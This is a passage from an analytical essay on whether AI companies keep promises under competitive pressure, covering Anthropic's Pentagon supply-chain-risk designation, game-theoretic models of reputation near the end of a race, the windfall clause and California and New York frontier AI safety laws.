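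The two laws are worded differently. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that this did not require malice. It also found that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, and that its public advocacy played no part. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

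Steptoe reports that the majority relied partly on two incidents: Claude had turned down requests from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin's account makes both look less alarming. She found that an agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in what may be the same military operation, but Amodei had told the department that the company did not object.

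The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects more broadly that if being able to limit its product is enough to make a supplier a security risk, then a logistics company that will not send staff into a war zone without protection might be one too.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had applied a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026) thinks this one has a good chance because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.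 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. His list is much broader than the two restrictions in the court record, and the difference remains unexplained.

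### What the refusal cost

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded damages. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise its losses in court, since it was asking judges for urgent help.

Anthropic's direct losses were probably small. Government agencies provide less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about an eighth of 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. Any larger loss must have come from contractors and other businesses that avoided Claude. Anthropic told investors only that it "may experience material revenue losses".

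Lin's ruling limits the indirect damage but does not end it. Mondaq notes that defence contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the order as active, and a cautious company may choose another model.

Anthropic kept growing after the government punished it for keeping its restrictions. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute, some consumers switched to Claude in support, and the company went on to challenge for the lead. This counts against the claim that races favour companies that break their promises, but Anthropic withstood the punishment mostly because it sold so little to the government. A company that depended on defence contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

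The government also did not use all its power. In June the Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. There is no public evidence that it was punishing Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute, but the episode shows that officials can halt sales of a company's best products almost overnight.

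### Rivals that changed their rules earlier

OpenAI and Google had loosened their restrictions well before the ultimatum. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

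| Company | Restrictions | Defence work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed its general military ban in January 2024 | Anti-drone work with the arms maker Anduril from December 2024; award of up to $200 million in June 2025; classified networks from February 2026 |
| Google | Removed its weapons and surveillance pledge in February 2025 | Award of up to $200 million in July 2025; Gemini on the military's GenAI.mil platform from December 2025 |
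| Anthropic | Offered to drop all but two restrictions during talks in 2025 and 2026 | Award of up to $200 million in July 2025; designation as a supply-chain risk in March 2026 |

In the 2025 awards, Anthropic received the same maximum sum with its two restrictions in force as rivals that had already loosened theirs. The restrictions hurt the company only when the government stopped tolerating them. A company therefore cannot know, when it promises a use restriction, how much keeping it will hurt, because a new minister can decide not to accept it.

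Both rivals revised their rules before accepting the work, so neither clearly broke a promise. The revisions do seem to have weakened their restrictions, and defence contracts and geopolitics were both likely motives. When Google dropped its pledge, its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

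### Reliable suppliers and obedient ones

If a state wants a supplier that reliably does what it has agreed to do, a company that negotiates hard over its terms and then keeps them meets that need. If the state wants a supplier that will accept any lawful order, a company that agrees to everything promises that, though it might not follow through.

The Pentagon had rewarded reliability when it vetted Anthropic for 18 months, approved it for classified work and kept buying from it. Lin found that, apart from the negotiations over restrictions, the company had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. But in 2026 the Pentagon wanted obedience and rewarded companies that offered it. Anthropic lost its place because it refused a new contract, although it had not broken its existing one.

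This result counts against the counterclaim that governments support companies because they keep their word. It may even reward insincerity, since a company that privately meant to refuse certain orders could have signed the "all lawful uses" clause and avoided the designation. Anthropic's openness about its limits gave officials a reason to exclude it.

Capability still mattered more than either quality in the short run, because the United States could punish Anthropic more easily than it could stop using its models. Freedom Bunker reports that the Pentagon used the models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

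### When governments reward safeguards

Governments favour constrained companies in some settings. Security clearances and cloud certifications keep unvetted suppliers out of sensitive work, which gives companies that have passed the checks an advantage. But these checks mostly protect the government's own secrets and systems, and passing them did not save Anthropic when the dispute turned to what the government might do with Claude.

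The White House Accord of September 2026 came four days after the appeals court's ruling. Anthropic was among the signatories, so the government was asking a company it had blacklisted to help set an example of responsible conduct. The accord's outside assessments could help buyers tell careful companies from careless ones. But the accord is voluntary, and it would favour careful companies only if officials used the assessments to decide who gets contracts, permits or lighter supervision.

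The European Union comes closer to offering such a reward. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI can use the code to show they comply with the law, and the European Commission has promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta refused to sign in 2025, which suggests it did not consider the reward worth the constraint.

American rules are moving slowly in the same direction. Broadband Breakfast reports that a June executive order set up voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency, and that OpenAI told California's governor it would support compulsory annual audits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair. Legal penalties could help companies that keep their promises as much as a contract would, because they make carelessness more expensive. If every company has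 to pass the same audit, careless companies can't save money by skipping it.

### When the racers are countries

The argument that a race favours the least restrained also applies to states. Americans who make it say that a democracy that limits itself will lose to China, whose government faces fewer objections from courts, voters and companies. A heading in Hegseth's January memorandum expressed the general attitude: "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

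Pause pledges and use restrictions have different effects, though this argument often treats them as the same. A pause slows the development of better models, while Anthropic's two restrictions slowed no training. They denied the United States two uses of one company's models, and the government could look for other suppliers. How much that matters depends on whether the models are good enough for those uses. If Anthropic was right that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, a rival country that used similar models in such weapons would gain little and might kill its own soldiers. If Anthropic was wrong, or if models become reliable enough, the restriction could put the United States at a military disadvantage.

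The usual reply to the concern that pauses and safety work help China catch up is that access to chips matters more. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

Rough arithmetic supports the reply. If progress were proportional to research computing, the roughly 6% that Anthropic reported spending on safety would slow it by about three weeks a year. At that rate, a six-month lead, Amodei's lowest estimate of America's lead over China, would last more than eight years. Anthropic's delay from November to January was longer, but it was partly meant to make the next model harder to steal, and a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the model.

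These figures leave out the delays that a very dangerous model might require, which could last many months. Smugglers also get around chip controls, and the controls give China a strong reason to build its own chips. American policy has been inconsistent too. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Supporters argued that such sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but selling China better chips is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race is too close to allow two restrictions on Claude.

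Chip controls and caution can work together, since a larger lead gives a country more time to spend on safety. Amodei relies on this when he proposes that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. A country that follows this rule can be cautious while it is well ahead, but it will give up that caution as its rival catches up. Countries, unlike companies, rarely leave the race or get replaced by newcomers, so competition between them seems more likely to erode restraint than to select for states that never had any.

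Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted the call to slow down. Trump has largely rejected demands for more regulation, as Mint reported, and said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", though he had dinner with Amodei soon afterwards. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, and the United States also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios. Talks fall well short of the limits Amodei wants, but governments would probably need a channel like this before they could agree on any limits.

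Even if China and the United States were both willing to slow down, they would have to check on each other. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works on national security at OpenAI, urged American negotiators to "be very aware of what information you are able to expect in return". A military rival may value what its inspectors learn about a laboratory's progress more than the promise to slow down.

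## Whether a reputation still binds when the race is nearly won

Staff, investors, customers and governments can reward a company for keeping its word only while it needs something from them. The English government repaid its lenders partly because it expected to need them again in the next war. A company that is about to win an AI race may not expect to need anyone again. If its AI can do its researchers' work and no rival can catch up, it loses little by breaking its promises to the people who helped it. A reputation for keeping promises could therefore be valuable to the company for most of the race and lose that value just before the company has to keep its most valuable promises, including any promise to share its gains.

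### When breaking a promise starts to pay

Economists often study this problem as a repeated game. In Kreps's (1990) version, from *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller, and a trusted seller decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. A seller who abuses it gains once but may lose all later sales.

Suppose a company's supporters are worth 2 to it, after the cost of the promise, in every period in which it keeps a promise. If it breaks the promise, it gains an extra 10 at once, but its supporters leave and it loses the income of 2 from the next period on. Let δ be the chance that the race continues for another period, and assume that support is worth nothing once the race is over. The expected future income from keeping the promise is then 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, which equals 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is worthwhile only if this is at least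 10, so δ must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If the chance of the race ending is more than one in six per period, the company does better by breaking its promise.

| Chance that the race ends, per period | Further periods expected | Value of future support | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 38 | Keep |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | Keep |
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 10 | Equal |
| 25% | 3 | 6 | Break |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Break |

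If each period lasts three months, a one-in-six chance per period that the race ends means roughly even odds that it ends within a year. A company could reach that point while most people still thought the race would last for years.

The gain from breaking a promise may also grow. If it rises from 10 to 100, breaking the promise becomes worthwhile once the chance of the race ending exceeds about 2% per period. This especially affects benefit-sharing promises, because the more a company wins, the more it gains by keeping everything. Pause pledges have a similar weakness, since a company that ignores one near the end might win the whole race.

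### How an unscrupulous company can pass for a scrupulous one

If everyone knew which period would be the last and that the company cared only about its own profit, trust might never begin. The company would break its promise in the last period, so nobody would support it then. It would therefore have nothing to lose by breaking the promise one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period.

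Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little uncertainty about motives changes this result. They studied a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. If competitors think there is even a small chance that the store likes fighting, a store that dislikes it has a reason to fight the early ones to scare off the rest. A reputation for honesty can work the same way. An actor without scruples may imitate a scrupulous one until near the end, because each honest act helps it keep its support.

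For example, suppose an AI race has the same payoffs as before and everyone knows it will last ten periods. Outsiders initially think there is a 10% chance the company is scrupulous, meaning it would never break its promise. They support it only if they think it is at least 50% likely to keep the promise in the current period. The table is for a company that has kept its promise so far.

| Period | Outsiders' belief that the company is scrupulous | Chance that an unscrupulous company keeps its promise |
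|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10% | 100% |
| 7 | 10% | 78% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 43% |
| 9 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |

Outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of company apart in the first six periods, because both behave identically. An unscrupulous company cannot safely wait until the last period to break its promise, because outsiders would expect this and withdraw first. Some unscrupulous companies therefore break their promise early, which makes the companies that haven't done so look more trustworthy. From the eighth period on, outsiders are only just willing to help, and in each period there is a one in six chance that they withdraw for good.

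Half of the companies that still have their supporters and a perfect record in the tenth period are unscrupulous, and all of these break their promises then. Trust has still done some good, since the share of scrupulous companies has risen from 10% to 50%, which partly supports the counterclaim. But the unscrupulous companies are separated from the scrupulous ones only at the end, too late to help a researcher choosing an employer or an investor choosing a company in the third period.

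In practice, outsiders do not calculate this precisely, and companies do not come in just two kinds. Even so, a race that rewards trust can select for companies that only seem bound by their promises. If no company can reach the front without a good record, all the leaders will have one, and outsiders cannot use it to tell which leaders intend to keep their promises and which are waiting to break them.

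A broken promise is more informative than a kept one, because a company that breaks its word early, while it still needs support, has shown that it lacks either scruples or patience, whereas one that keeps its word at that stage may only be protecting its income. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers people whose motives others cannot observe. They can become credible only by acting reliably, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting that credibility.

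The best evidence of sincerity is a sacrifice too large for future support to make up for. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is moderately good evidence by this standard. The company lost little directly, but it could not have known how far the government would go.

Sanctions can fail for the same reason as reputation. In the pact that Han and colleagues modelled, cheating slows a developer in later rounds, so one who first cheats in the last round escapes the penalty. The cheaters in their model all develop unsafely from the start, which makes them much easier to deter than a developer who waits.

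### Reasons a winner might still keep its word

Some leaders keep promises because they believe in them. A leader who would give up more than 10 to avoid breaking his word would keep it in the example above, whatever the value of δ. But outsiders have to identify such leaders in advance, and an imitator has an incentive to sound just as sincere. Strong convictions can also lead someone to break a promise. A leader who is sure he would spend the money better than the promised recipients might keep it with a clear conscience.

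Leaders also retire, sell their companies or lose their jobs. Kreps argued that a reputation can belong to a company rather than to the person who built it, and so can outlast the founders. Founders who are about to sell therefore still have a reason to protect the company's reputation, even if they no longer need it themselves, because a buyer will pay for it. That reason is much weaker when the company itself no longer needs a good reputation.

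Employees can refuse to help break a promise, although OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to restore a chief executive, not to enforce a promise. That power depends on the company needing them. Anthropic plans for its models to help build their successors, and once models do most of the research, a refusal by researchers will matter much less. Employees who own shares would also gain if the company kept money it had promised to give away, so they might object less to a broken benefit-sharing promise than to a dangerous release.

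A company that is unsure when the race will end has another reason to keep its promises, because if it breaks them too early, it loses support it still needs. In the example, this deters a breach as long as the company puts the chance of the race ending below one in six. But a company sees its own training results before outsiders do. If it puts the chance at 30% while its supporters put it at 5%, they will keep supporting a company that would already gain by breaking its promise. Embedded evaluators could reduce this advantage if they had enough access to see how close the company was to winning.

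The race may also end without a single winner. Suppose it has a 25% chance of ending in each period, but in half of those cases the company still needs customers, chips and permits as much as before. The chance that it stops needing others is then 12.5% per period, and future support is worth 14, so the company does better by keeping the promise. This reply is the most persuasive for now, because the leading American companies are close together. It would be weaker if self-improving AI turned a short lead into a permanent one.

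### The windfall clause

A company could also sign a contract that someone else can enforce. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies legally commit to donating part of any extremely large profits, and that they do so before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. A longer report, *The Windfall Clause* by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), gives illustrative rates:

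| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of profits within this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profits equaled 2% of world output would donate about a tenth of them. In 2018, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm with profits above the first band. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing.

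The clause is cheap to sign early. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion a year from then on. For a company with a 1% chance of earning those profits, they put the expected cost of signing in 2019 at about $650 million, although their stated assumptions seem to give nearer $1 billion. By the same method, a company with an even chance of earning those profits within five years would face an expected cost of about $1.5 trillion. A company close to winning would therefore be much less willing to sign, and one that had signed early would have a strong incentive to get out.

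Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that this could make a public-spirited winner less likely. They suggest making the donation in shares and letting the company give new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on windfall profits. That should make it easier to raise money, but the new investors would be paid before the public. If a company needed hundreds of billions of dollars, the public might receive much less than the original clause seemed to provide.

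#### Its effect on racing

The windfall clause could make the race itself safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds it to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams skimp on safety because they hate to lose. When the winner gives part of its prize to causes the losers also value, losing is less bad, so companies have less reason to take risks.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leading company is ahead by 0.2. Without a clause, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If every company has pledged half the prize, and each considers the donations only 0.2 times as bad as a disaster, the leader raises its safety level to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.65, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to it than the money it gives away.

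The paper finds that companies gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous. To stop them from waiting for others to sign, it suggests a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. It also finds that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning how far ahead or behind they were, though the leader would often want to weaken it. If the companies in this example had pledged the whole prize, the leader would prefer to pledge about 65%, the smallest share that still gives complete safety.

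These results concern a company that is still racing. Once it has won with an AI that works, it has already had the benefit of the extra safety, and it gains by keeping the money it promised. The paper concedes that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. If competitors expect that to happen, losing is as bad for them as it was without the clause, so they have the same reason to take risks. The clause therefore makes the race safer only if companies believe somebody will be able to enforce it afterwards.

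The choice of recipient also matters. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* considers a version in which the winning chief executive decides where the donations go. In the model, that would make winning more attractive without making defeat much easier to accept, since rivals may not favor the same causes as the winner. A board might stop the chief executive from spending the money on personal luxuries but still allow a great deal of discretion.

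#### Its enforcement in court

O'Keefe and colleagues expect the clause to be binding in the United States, either as an ordinary contract or as a promise to charity. Under Delaware law, shareholders would normally have about three years from the signing to challenge it, and later payments would not restart that period. The deadline would protect the promise from shareholders who objected only once the payments became large, whereas a time limit defeated Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding promises.

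They also examine several ways to avoid paying. A company might move its profits to a subsidiary, but the clause could cover every company in the group. It might pay its profits out as dividends, but it would first have to account for what it owed. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit, so it would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

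The last answer is less convincing when the sale comes early. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that a company could sell or license the technology just before it became enormously profitable. The post concerns English law and was written by a law student who shelved the project in 2023. If the buyer had acted in good faith, a court would probably not undo the deal. The recipients could claim damages, but they would have to prove that a windfall had been a realistic prospect. A sceptical judge might dismiss that as speculation until the profits arrived.

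The post also describes efficient breach, the legal term for breaking a contract because that costs less than performing it. Suppose a company owes $488 billion and thinks there is a 60% chance that a court will make it pay in full. If it refuses to pay, its expected bill is about $293 billion plus legal fees, nearly $200 billion less than it owes.

Some changes to the contract would help. Experts chosen in advance could set the damages, although the company would want sceptics on the panel. The company could promise a special class of shares, since an English court is more likely to order it to hand over something unique than to pay money. The post says none of its suggestions is foolproof and recommends getting an experienced barrister's opinion.

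### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report certain dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

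Under these laws, a company that ignores its published framework is breaking the law as well as a promise. It can still change the framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that wants to drop an expensive safeguard can therefore revise the document openly and then comply with the new version. The law makes secret breaches riskier, but it doesn't prevent the kind of revision that has already weakened many pause pledges.

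A company can also decide which promises to put in the legally binding document. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another that reflects what they really intend. The separation may be innocent, since lawyers want a legal document to promise no more than the company is certain to deliver. Either way, California will not necessarily enforce the more ambitious policy.

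The fines are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every six and a half minutes at its October rate. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lawsuit could do more damage than the fine by exposing internal documents or alarming customers who can still go elsewhere.

Liability for actual harm could cost much more. In his second pacing essay, Amodei argued that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. He also wants independent audits of companies' risk reports. Mowshowitz supports the audits but doubts they will be very effective, because a company could write a report that meets the rules but reveals little.

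Neither state's law covers benefit-sharing promises. The frameworks concern catastrophic risks, so a company could follow its own framework, win the race safely and keep all the money.

### Enforcement against a very powerful winner

The windfall clause is harder for a company to change on its own than a safety framework, but the people who could enforce the clause have fewer powers than a state.

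| Device | Who can change it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The company and the body that receives the donations, by agreement | The body that receives the donations |
| SB 53 | The company can revise its framework; California's legislature can amend the law | California's attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation |
| RAISE Act | The company can revise its framework; New York's legislature can amend the law | New York's attorney general |

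Whether a windfall clause survives could depend on who appoints the managers of the body that receives the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over how the money is spent, to make them more willing to sign. If a company could also choose the managers, it might end up negotiating with its friends. The state laws are vulnerable too, because Congress could override them. Amodei opposes broad federal preemption, in which a national law would stop states from making their own rules, but other companies may lobby for it.

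A company that owed money under the clause would, almost by definition, be one of the world's most powerful organisations. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it might defeat every legal challenge, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They propose that the company pay its opponents' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would help the company in court. Those terms could make an ordinary lawsuit fairer, but a company willing to threaten a judge would be very unlikely to give its opponents its best AI.

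The state laws are backed by police and the power to seize property, but a government that depends on the winner's AI may be reluctant to punish the winner. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed, even though Claude had capable rivals. The owner of an AI with no close substitute would be in a much stronger position. If the government itself controlled the AI, neither state's attorney general could do much about it.

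This is a strong reason to transfer some of the gains before anyone wins. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to everyone. It would affect companies immediately, so they would get used to sharing before the sums became enormous. But the shares would be very expensive, and boards commonly block unwanted buyers from acquiring stakes as small as 10 to 15%. The share structure of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would prevent the fund from buying meaningful control at any price.

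The OpenAI Foundation already owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it does not have to wait for the company to keep a promise to hand over shares. It would still need working courts if OpenAI tried to move its most valuable AI into a company the foundation had no stake in.
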